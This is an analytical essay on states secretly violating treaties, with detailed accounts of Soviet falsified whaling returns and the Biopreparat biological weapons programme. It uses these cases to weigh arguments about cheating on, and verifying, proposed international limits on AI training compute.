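# Secret violations of past arms and whaling treaties, and whether they justify expecting cheating on AI limits

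## Covert treaty violation and the four agreements

States sometimes sign a treaty, declare that they comply with it, and break it in secret. Four documented cases are Soviet whaling after the Second World War, the Soviet biological weapons programme, a Soviet radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In 2026, while the United States and China considered talks on artificial intelligence (AI), American opponents of a binding agreement cited this history to argue that a rival would also cheat on limits to AI development.

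*AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 commentary from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomes talks between Washington and Beijing but warns against signing anything. It argues that when compliance is hard to check, a formal limit holds back the party that honours it and gives an advantage to the party that does not. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control partly "because Beijing intends to cheat". They say the rule of law would make Americans obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. They see the same pattern in Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and in Soviet nuclear arms control, and they put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

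States did secretly violate particular treaties, but it is disputed how much those cases show about AI limits. R Street Institute calls the 1972 ban on biological weapons a failure because the Soviet Union secretly built a vast arsenal despite it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists the same ban among the most successful arms control agreements despite the violations, and notes that few agreements have had none. CNAS is judging restraint across all states, while R Street is judging whether the one rival that mattered most kept its word. For a bargain between two great powers, the rival's compliance plainly matters more, though the Soviet case leaves open whether better verification would have changed the rival's conduct.

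### Covert defection and its neighbours

Covert defection means breaking a treaty in secret while remaining a party and claiming to comply. Lists of broken promises also include several other kinds of conduct, which call for different remedies.

Japan withdrew openly from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship tonnage of five powers, after coming to reject the ratios behind the caps. In December 1934 its ambassador in Washington, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo was giving notice under Article 23 of the treaty. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but conceded that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, and pointed out that the limits would stay in force until the end of 1936. The other navies therefore had two years' warning. R Street Institute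 leaves out that interval, dating both the withdrawal and the start of unrestricted building to 1934. Its underlying complaint still holds, because a decade of planning within the limits had shaped the other fleets, and two years may not be enough to undo that. But R Street Institute also attributes both the naval case and the biological one to the same causes, that verification was difficult and defectors had little to lose. Difficult verification played no part in Japan's withdrawal, because Japan announced it in writing.

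Versailles also fits the pattern poorly. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the other parties knew of the German violations but lacked the political will to act, so more inspectors would not have solved the problem.

Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, trace many of the early compliance concerns between the United States and the Soviet Union to vague or ambiguous treaty language. Two governments can sincerely read an unclear clause differently, so the two countries set up standing commissions where their delegates could try to resolve such disputes.

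Lawful activity can also look like a breach, most often where the technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. For example, according to the U.S. Department of State's article-by-article reading of the 1972 missile defence treaty, the two sides agreed to restrict large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, but exempted those that track objects in outer space. A satellite photograph of a radar building does not settle how its operators intend to use it.

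### Why secrecy can pay

All four treaties allowed parties to withdraw lawfully. A party could leave the missile defence treaty on six months' notice and the nuclear and biological treaties on three months' notice, in each case with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests. A government could leave the whaling convention on 30 June of any year if it gave notice by 1 January. A state that cheats in secret forgoes withdrawal because giving notice would alert the other parties and release them from the treaty. The whaling convention made this release explicit. Once one government gave notice, any other had a month from receiving its copy to do the same and leave on the same day.

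A party that secretly violates a treaty gains whatever the forbidden activity yields, and gains more because its rivals, unaware of the violation, are still forgoing it. The advantage lasts until they find out and catch up. Treaty membership may also bring benefits. The nuclear treaty, for instance, gives its parties a right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, which is very useful to a government with a hidden weapons programme. Dodge and Hochberg point to a further disadvantage for the honest side, which learns less about the prohibited weapons than a cheater who keeps working on them.

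How much a state gains by violating a treaty depends on how much the treaty constrains it. Podvig and Woolf note that some of the Soviet-American agreements did little more than ratify forces that the two sides would have chosen anyway. Both had already concluded, for example, that missile defences were expensive and achieved little. Exceeding a limit of that kind would have harmed the violator politically and given it little military advantage. From the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators therefore designed their verification arrangements around "militarily significant" violations, meaning breaches large enough to change the balance of power if nobody answered them in time. The American negotiator Paul Nitze, defending a later treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate in 1988, promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some indication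 of a meaningful Soviet deployment.

### How parties check on one another

Verification means gathering evidence on a party's conduct and judging from it whether the party complies. Podvig and Woolf stress that the data are often ambiguous and that governments sometimes judge compliance on political rather than technical grounds, so two governments can disagree about the same evidence.

The superpowers at first gathered evidence by national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. These let it watch another party without entering its territory, which mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union. *The politics of verification*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the 1980s, describes a long deadlock in which the United States called promises without controls empty, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection without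 disarmament as espionage. The Soviet fear had some basis, since the data that show compliance can also help to aim missiles. SIPRI also says that American officials who disliked a proposed treaty on principle sometimes attacked it in public as unverifiable, because that was the easier case to make. It finds genuine worries about verification in the great majority of arms control proposals, and does not claim to know how much of the argument was posture.

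Safeguards are more intrusive. They are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States report their material and where they hold it, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. This comparison does not cover undeclared sites, where a state does treaty-relevant work without telling inspectors. The gap still shows in the agency's annual findings. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had granted it wider access. For 61 others in that group, it could draw this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared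 material or activities.

Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the formal objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Whether detection is timely depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to go from its current position to the forbidden capability. If the other parties need four months to notice a breach and six to respond, a breakout time of a year leaves them a two-month margin. If the breakout time is eight months, they would have time to protest but not to stop the violator.

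### What the four treaties forbade and who could check

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty with the least checking, bans the weapons that are perhaps the easiest to hide. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as protection against disease. Legality depends on purpose, so a culture that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory may be unlawful in a weapons plant. The convention created no inspectorate. A party that suspects another may consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introductory note to the convention, contrasts this with other treaties of the same years, which did provide for monitoring. France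 abstained when the General Assembly voted on the text in 1971, in part because it thought the controls inadequate. The convention still has no verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that President Trump announced an international effort to enforce it using an AI verification system.

Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), each government supplied its own inspectors. The convention banned the killing of right whales and gray whales, except for aboriginal use, and protected calves and the females accompanying them. It also set minimum lengths for other species and capped the Antarctic catch of baleen whales at 16,000 "blue-whale units" a season, with one blue whale equal to two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. At least two inspectors had to sail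 on every factory ship, the large vessel that processed the catch. The government with jurisdiction over the ship appointed and paid them, and it also prosecuted any offences. The International Whaling Commission's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1961) still contained the rule on appointment and pay.

Everything else depended on the figures that these governments sent in. Each week they reported their Antarctic catch to a statistical bureau in Sandefjord, Norway. The International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body, or an agency acting for it, used the running total to calculate when the season had to end. A fleet that under-reported its catch would therefore have delayed the closing date.

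In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build a nationwide defence against long-range missiles or to "provide a base for such a defense". Each could defend two areas, a limit that a 1974 protocol cut to one. New radars for early warning of missile attack had to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward, where they could not track missiles passing overhead or guide interceptors towards them. Each side checked the other with its own remote sensors, called "national technical means", and had no right to visit. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. They took doubts about compliance to a joint Standing Consultative Commission.

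Only the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, brought in an outside inspectorate. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and five parties qualify. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The safeguards agreements follow a model that the agency's board approved in 1971, according to the IAEA's glossary. The treaty also protects an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so inspectors work at facilities that are themselves lawful and check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons.

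| Level of checking | Treaty | Who gathers the evidence | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BWC | No standing body; a party may complain to the Security Council | Almost anything done indoors |
| Self-reporting | Whaling convention | Inspectors whom the whaling government appoints and pays | Whatever that government omits from its returns |
| Remote sensing | ABM Treaty | Each side's own satellites and other sensors | Small or indoor work, and the purpose of a visible structure |
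| Inspection of declared sites | NPT | IAEA inspectors | Undeclared sites |

### What an AI limit would restrict

An AI limit here means a binding international rule that caps or forbids some AI development. Proposed caps usually apply to training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is roughly the number of chips times the calculations each chip actually performs per second times the length of the training run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and half as many chips would take 200 days to perform the same number.

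Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such a rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and any research its members consider dangerous, but people could keep using existing AI applications. R Street Institute objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model, the adjustable numbers inside it, doesn't track what the model can do. A cap on training compute uses a different measure, though it is debatable whether compute tracks capability any better. Dodge and Hochberg object instead that AI is dual-use, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign,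 and an inspector would find no change in the model. The limit remains hypothetical. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries (Ferguson (2026)).

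## Soviet whaling and false catch returns, 1948 to the 1990s

The Soviet Union signed the whaling convention in 1946 and began to break it in the Antarctic season of 1948–49, just as the convention took effect. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell reconstructed the fraud in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011) from declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. They attribute the starting date to the presence of Norwegians on the *Slava*, the first Soviet factory ship in the Antarctic, during its first two seasons. The illegal catches began only after those seasons.

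### Whaling to a plan

Before the war the Soviet Union had one small factory ship. By 1963 it had seven factory fleets, and the two largest employed more than a thousand people each. The state owned every fleet, and its planning committee, Gosplan, set yearly and monthly production targets. Crews that met a target earned a bonus of 25 per cent on top of their pay, or 60 per cent if they beat it by a fifth. Planners often raised the next target to match the last result. In 1961–62, for example, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons and produced about 141,900. The next season its target was 138,150 tons, which it also beat.

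Soviet planners measured output by the gross weight of the whales caught, a measure borrowed from fishing, where nearly the whole catch becomes product. Crews could not weigh a whale, so they looked up its weight in a table by species and length. A carcass that had rotted on the way to the factory ship counted in full, even if the crew threw it overboard after measuring it. To meet the plan, a fleet therefore needed to kill whales more than it needed to produce oil or meat, and the convention protected many of the whales within reach.

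The national inspectors worked for the ministry that ran the whaling, and they received the same production bonuses as the crew. Two inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet in 1967 described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations. They admitted that if the fleet had kept strictly to the rules, "the yearly plan target would not have been fulfilled". The fleet killed 132 fully protected right whales that season, and the inspectors recorded a fine for only one of the whales. Some inspectors did object. In 1968 one cabled Moscow that the *Vladivostok* fleet was killing protected bowhead whales, and two weeks later the ministry ordered the captain to stop. The delay suggests indifference, but the order shows that the ministry could stop an illegal hunt when it wanted to.

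### Two sets of records

The crew and the ship's scientists filled in a "whale passport" for every whale, giving its species, sex, length and place of capture. They had little reason to falsify it, because the state kept all such records secret. The inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the figures for foreign use. They deleted protected species, calves, nursing mothers and whales killed in closed areas or seasons, and added half a metre or a metre to the recorded lengths of whales just under the legal minimum. They left in a few violations to make the returns look realistic. According to most of the people whom Ivashchenko and colleagues interviewed, the fisheries ministry then combined the figures from all fleets and sent them to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics in Norway. Combining the figures let the ministry keep the national total within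 the permitted catch.

Deleting whales from the returns left oil and meat unaccounted for, so the officials invented catches of legal species to cover them. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009) describes a false entry that Yuri Mikhalev encountered as a young biologist after joining the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in 1964. The first whale he saw was a Bryde's whale killed in the Gulf of Aden. The senior biologist recorded it as a sei whale and said the KGB officer on board had told him to. Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic, so a correct entry would have shown that the fleet had been hunting on the way there, which the rules forbade.

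Ivashchenko and colleagues give Antarctic totals for 1946 to 1986. The table starts with the species that had the most unreported kills:

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue (including pygmy blue) | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
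| All species | 185,778 | 338,336 |

The fin whale is the only species in the table that the Soviet Union over-reported. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested that the inflated returns were meant to make the Antarctic limit appear to be reached sooner, so that the bureau would send every fleet home and the Soviet ships could carry on alone. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, looked briefly at the catch data and doubted that the over-reporting was large enough to do this. The totals support their doubt. At the convention's conversion rates, the reported blue, fin, humpback and sei whales come to about 36,700 blue-whale units and the whales actually killed to about 64,900, so the false returns as a whole would have kept the season open longer.

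The North Pacific figures took longer to correct because the true records were scattered. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2013), in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, used reports from Russian archives to count at least 190,183 whales killed there between 1948 and 1979, against 169,638 reported. Including estimates for the fleets and seasons without true records raises the number killed to 195,783. For both oceans, Ivashchenko and Clapham put the total at 534,119 whales killed, of which 178,726 went unreported. Estimates of more than 200,000 illegal kills predate the archive work. The difference between the true and reported totals understates the falsification, because each fin or sei whale that officials invented offsets a real whale they deleted.

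### How false returns misled the regulators

Sperm whales were the main Soviet catch in the North Pacific. The minimum legal length of 11.6 metres should have protected most females, because few grow that long. For 1970 and 1971 the Soviet Union reported catching 12,290 males and 1,789 females, but its secret scientific reports recorded 5,725 males and 9,011 females. The reported total was less than 5 per cent below the true one, so a check on overall numbers would have found little wrong. But females made up 61 per cent of the true catch and only 13 per cent of the reported one. Officials had reported several small females as one large male, which could plausibly have yielded the same amount of oil.

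The International Whaling Commission concluded from such figures that whalers were killing too many males. In June 1972 it lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take more females. Ivashchenko and colleagues point out that Soviet and Japanese fleets were already hunting the females heavily, so the new rule added to the damage.

Missing catches also distort estimates of how far a population has declined. Scientists compare the number of whales alive today with the number before whaling, which they work out partly from past catches. Suppose 10,000 whales remain and the records show 10,000 killed. Leaving aside births and natural deaths, the population seems to be at half its original size. If whalers really killed 40,000, it is at a fifth, and a quota based on the records could be disastrous.

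The Soviet deception harmed other whaling countries. In the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, Soviet fleets killed almost 25,000 humpback whales south of Australia and New Zealand. Both countries then had to close their shore whaling stations for lack of whales.

### What outsiders suspected

In 1965 the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough estimated death rates in two humpback populations and found them too high for the known catches to explain. After considering other possibilities, he concluded that somebody was killing large numbers illegally. He also cited two of the numbered steel tags that British scientists used to mark whales, which whalers returned when they found them in a carcass. In 1962 the Soviet Union had reported one from a sperm whale and the other from a fin whale, but the marking records showed that both had gone into humpbacks. Chittleborough did not name the country.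 According to Clapham and Ivashchenko, some people blamed the mismatch on copying errors, and nobody at the commission followed it up.

In June 1967, James Mills was flying to Nome, Alaska, when he photographed a Soviet catcher boat with its harpoon line out near gray whales, a protected species. A US Air Force crew then flew over the area and saw a Soviet factory ship with carcasses on deck, but could not identify the species. According to the official Soviet returns, the nearest factory ship was almost 800 miles away.

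None of this amounted to proof. A crew could cut up a whale in about half an hour, and after that the only evidence of its species, sex and length was in records that the Soviet state kept secret. Other governments had no right to put their own people on board, but they might have made more use of the evidence they had. The factory ships generally reported their true positions, which for much of the time were in warmer waters where female sperm whales gather. Ivashchenko and colleagues find it surprising that nobody asked how the ships were catching so many males there.

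At its 1965 meeting, the commission noted "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the length limit for sperm whales on a large scale, according to *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016). The commission named no country and took no action. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the commission knew the Soviet Union was cheating, but probably did not know how much.

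### Observers from other whaling nations

Norway proposed international observers in 1955, but they did not start work until 1972. The convention provided only for national inspectors, and an early meeting summary, *International Whaling Commission*, records a request that the United States draft an amendment so members could consider adding independent observers. In October 1963 the five nations then whaling in the Antarctic, including the Soviet Union, signed an *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*. It gave foreign observers access to the ships' operations and records, but no power to interfere. It could take effect only when all five governments had accepted it, so any one of them could delay it. The Soviet Union opposed the scheme for many years. By the time observers went aboard, the heaviest hunting was over. The Soviet sperm whale catch in the North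 Pacific had fallen from 15,205 in 1966 to 5,641 in 1971.

The observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Soviet observers sailed with Japanese fleets. Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet ships, which gave some of its observers a reason to overlook violations. Officers also invited observers to a cabin for food and vodka while the crew brought illegal whales aboard, and no observer could watch the deck 24 hours a day. Mikhalev and two colleagues later described how the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet killed three minke whales and reported them as two larger ones. The crew called the unrecorded animals "green whales". Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports at least 17 known illegal Soviet kills in the observer scheme's first year.

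Even with compromised observers, the observer scheme seems to have made fraud on the earlier scale much harder. The large-scale illegal hunt ended in 1972, and from 1973 to 1979 the Soviet returns for North Pacific sperm whales match the secret reports almost exactly. The observers were not the only reason, since a lower size limit introduced in 1972 made more of the catch legal and left less to hide. Ivashchenko and colleagues judge that deception and complicit observers subverted the scheme, but that seems too harsh a verdict on the scheme as a whole.

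### Testing Japan's returns against Soviet records

The secret Soviet records later helped to expose false Japanese returns. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compared the lengths of female sperm whales reported by Japanese factory fleets in the North Pacific with the true lengths recorded by Soviet fleets there. For 1968 and 1969, Japan reported 1,568 females and listed 1,525 of them (97.3 per cent) as at least 11.6 metres long. Soviet fleets killed 12,578 females in those years, and only 824 (6.6 per cent) were that long.

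To allow for the possibility that Japanese crews were choosier or more skilful, Ivashchenko and Clapham divided the number of legal-sized females by the number of days each catcher boat had worked. The Japanese rate was still 7.6 times the Soviet rate in 1968 and 9.1 times in 1969. Greater selectivity is unlikely to explain the gap, because Soviet crews had production targets to meet and wanted the largest whales they could find. The gap also persisted where the two countries hunted side by side. In part of the eastern North Pacific in August 1969, Japan reported that 454 of its 461 females were of legal size. The Soviet *Slava* fleet killed 250 females in the same region that month, of which eight were of legal size.

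Clapham and Ivashchenko repeated the test in the Southern Hemisphere with records from a single Soviet fleet, the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy*. Between 1960 and 1971 that fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 153, or 2.8 per cent, reached the legal length. Japan reported 5,799 females and listed 5,686, or 98.1 per cent, as legal. It recorded 88.5 per cent of all its females as between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long, just above the limit. Nobody can estimate the length of a swimming whale accurately enough to produce that pattern by choosing which whales to shoot.

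After observers arrived in 1972, the share of females in Japan's Southern Hemisphere catch that were above the old size limit fell to 9.1 per cent. The two biologists treat this drop as further evidence of earlier fraud. It is weaker evidence than the comparison between fleets, because whalers could now lawfully take smaller females, so the share of large ones would have fallen even in honest returns.

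The length tests show that Japan's returns were false, but not how many whales, if any, Japan left out. No secret set of records from the Japanese factory fleets is known. There is more direct evidence for Japan's coastal whaling, where retired company staff and biologists had kept true figures. Kasuya (1999), in *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics*, found the coastal sperm whale data unreliable in total numbers, length and sex ratio, though to an unknown extent. When Mikhalev raised the Soviet violations with the KGB officer on his ship, the officer replied that the Japanese, the Norwegians and everyone else were doing the same. He was partly right about Japan, although there is no evidence that its cheating approached the Soviet scale or that its government planned it.

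### How the records survived

Once the scientists had finished their reports, the rules required staff to destroy the whale passports, usually by burning them. Dmitriy Tormosov, a biologist who had also served as an inspector, thought this an unacceptable waste of data. He secretly kept more than 57,000 passports from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet, covering 15 years of whaling. In Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), the editors write that several biologists took considerable personal risks to save true records. Officials who had promoted the illegal hunt destroyed many other records.

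Internal protests had achieved nothing, and when Mikhalev and other biologists complained, the authorities stopped Mikhalev's pay for eight months. The truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and partly by chance. In 1992 the South African biologist Peter Best complained that he had too few right whale foetuses for a study of pregnancy in the species. His American colleague Robert Brownell mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, a whale biologist who advised President Boris Yeltsin, and Yablokov offered data on several hundred foetuses. Whalers were supposed to have left right whales alone since 1935, so they could not have obtained that many legally.

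Yablokov disclosed the fraud in November 1993, in a speech to a conference of marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas. Tormosov, Mikhalev, the Vladivostok biologist Alfred Berzin and others then worked with foreign colleagues to replace the false figures. By then the large-scale hunt had been over for about twenty years, and it was too late for the commission to correct the quotas it had set. The Russian government did not fully accept the new figures. As late as 2008, according to the editors of Berzin's memoir, it wanted to review any interpretation of what it called "alternative catch data".

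### A plan target as the motive

The whaling fraud did nothing for Soviet security, unlike violations of arms treaties. Whaling made economic sense at first, because the war had left the country desperately short of fats and oil. But the targets kept rising after the need faded, and Ivashchenko and colleagues note that there was little demand for many of the products. When Mikhalev and his colleagues eventually complained to the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, the minister offered to end the whaling at once if they could tell him what would replace it in the Five-Year Plan. Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, and Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job."

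Clapham and Ivashchenko describe the illegal hunt as official policy, and the ministry's part in preparing the false returns supports this. But the fleets sometimes deceived their superiors too. In 1968 the *Vladivostok* fleet left its bowhead whales out of its production report and listed extra fin and sei whales instead, even though the report was secret and no foreigner would read it. After 1972, crews who adjusted their catch figures also had to keep them low enough that the ministry would not raise the next year's target. Both examples suggest that many participants were protecting their own bonuses and jobs rather than carrying out a strategy against other whaling nations.

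If the Soviet Union had openly withdrawn from the whaling treaty, its competitors would have been free to hunt the same whales without limits. By staying in and cheating, it met its targets for longer than the whale populations could sustain. Its own scientists had repeatedly warned the ministry about the overhunting. In 1967 the biologists on two North Pacific fleets reported that the Gulf of Alaska, the Bering Sea and the waters around the Aleutian Islands had lost all value for whaling, and that the industry was already having to cut its targets.

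## Biopreparat and the Biological Weapons Convention, 1971 to the present

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. By then Britain, which had already ended its own programme, was proposing a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier talks had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that the two governments deleted the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification.

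Both deletions later helped the Soviet Union. The convention forbids developing biological weapons but does not mention research, so a laboratory could study a dangerous germ for years before anyone could say that it had broken the rules. Without inspections, nobody could check what a laboratory was doing. The United States probably could not have got more. According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), Moscow would not consider on-site verification of any kind before 1986, so the alternative in 1972 was probably no treaty.

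At the very end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention a few months later, and the programme became a violation when the treaty took effect in 1975. When the Soviet government ratified the treaty that year, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

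*Biopreparat* (Chas Bartolome, 2022) dates the Soviet biological weapons programme from 1928 or earlier to September 1992, which makes it the longest such programme of the twentieth century. The American programme lasted 27 years.

### A weapons programme inside a civilian industry

The expansion brought a new organisation, Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical body. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, dates its creation to 1973 and describes it as a cover for offensive research, development and production. It worked alongside the defence ministry's institutes and facilities under the ministries of agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites across the four bodies, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists slightly more: five military facilities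 and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, some of them in the Academy of Sciences.

At least seven or eight of the plants existed mainly for mobilisation. The government would order them to start production if it expected a major war with the United States, and within a year of that order they could together have begun making thousands of tonnes of agent. In peacetime they did not have to hold any forbidden agent, so an inspector might have found little more than large fermentation tanks, which vaccine makers also use. An unusually strong building or a space for filling weapons would have been harder to explain.

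The Soviet Union also kept a stockpile, but its military value is uncertain. Leitenberg found that the available bombs and spray systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets. The violation was certainly militarily significant for America's European allies, but the threat to the United States was mainly to its forces abroad.

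Civilian cover worked because most of the equipment and much of the knowledge in biology are dual-use, and satellites could not show which organism was growing in a plant's tanks. In 1963, long before Biopreparat existed, an official American intelligence estimate quoted by Leitenberg identified no Soviet plant for mass-producing biological agents, but warned that ordinary vaccine plants could supply them in quantity.

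About 15 per cent of the institutes' work was civilian, and they could truthfully describe this part to local people. Staff who needed a better explanation were told that they were developing defences against germ warfare, which the convention allows. Only a few had clearance to know that the work was offensive. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, in Siberia, 30 of some 4,200 employees had it. Many others must have guessed, and Igor Domaradsky, one of the programme's senior scientists, thought that only a child could have failed to guess. But a guess is of limited use to a foreign government. A Soviet whaler could see that the animal on deck was a protected species, while a technician tending a culture often could not check what it was for.

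The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in each institute to control the institute's documents and communications. The public knew little about the rules the programme was breaking. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles stating what it banned and what its parties had to destroy.

Official Soviet declarations supported the cover story. At a conference of the convention's parties in 1986, the Soviet ambassador said that his country neither possessed biological weapons nor did research aimed at producing them. The parties also agreed to exchange information about some of their laboratories, and in October 1987 the Soviet Union listed five that belonged to the defence ministry. The much larger network of nominally civilian laboratories became known only in 1989, through a later Soviet declaration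 and a defector.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

The best early clue was an accidental anthrax outbreak that killed people in 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. A military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where they fell ill (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This explanation was not absurd, since people can catch anthrax by eating infected livestock.

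American officials suspected a leak but had poor evidence, most of it second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. Deaths continued for nearly two months, which some analysts thought two routes of infection would explain better than one. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine the material. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, Meselson doubted both the theory of an accidental release and the reliability of its sources. But in 1994, after fieldwork in the city, he and his colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from the military facility.

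Even proof of a leak would not have settled whether the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, because Moscow could have admitted to an accident in a defensive laboratory. Instead it denied any accident, and for more than a decade its officials had to defend the story that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the complaints were harming the convention and the wider improvement in relations. From 1984 the US government formally reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. It could not persuade everyone, because a natural outbreak remained a possible explanation and no outsider could visit the site.

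By 1990 Soviet citizens were asking the same questions. *Military Secret* (Zenova, 1990), an article in the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, called for an investigation into the deaths.

### Pasechnik's defection and Gorbachev's denials

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described the organisation's size and its efforts to engineer new germs, and the British shared his account with the United States. Leitenberg attributes the programme's exposure essentially to him. The arms control agreements made under Mikhail Gorbachev had not revealed it, and the Soviet Union had not yet collapsed.

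Officials in Moscow realised how much Pasechnik could disclose and disagreed about how to respond. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected. He insisted that there had been no accident at the military site and argued that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry gave way the next day. Yazov's second argument shows that even a partial admission had become difficult because it would have exposed the earlier denials as lies.

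On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint formal diplomatic protest, saying that they knew of a large secret programme. Biopreparat and the state commission for military industry drafted the reply. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, took the reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him that he knew "that none of what is written here is true".

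How much Gorbachev knew is partly in dispute. Leitenberg is certain from Politburo papers that he knew of the illegal programme and repeatedly denied its existence to President George Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Secretary of State James Baker. Hoffman finds his role unclear before 15 May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, responded to the démarche by sending Gorbachev a letter with some details of the programme. Gorbachev made his denials to Western leaders after receiving this letter, so both accounts agree that he knew of the programme when he denied it.

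Gorbachev very probably knew something earlier. The Politburo had been discussing biological weapons, under the name "Special Problems", since November 1986, when he had led the party for more than a year. Its members considered destroying the stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme, which would have removed the most incriminating evidence and left the capability in place. Destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Gorbachev may not have understood the programme's full scale, because Zaikov's letter was a selective account and military officials regularly lied to the Politburo.

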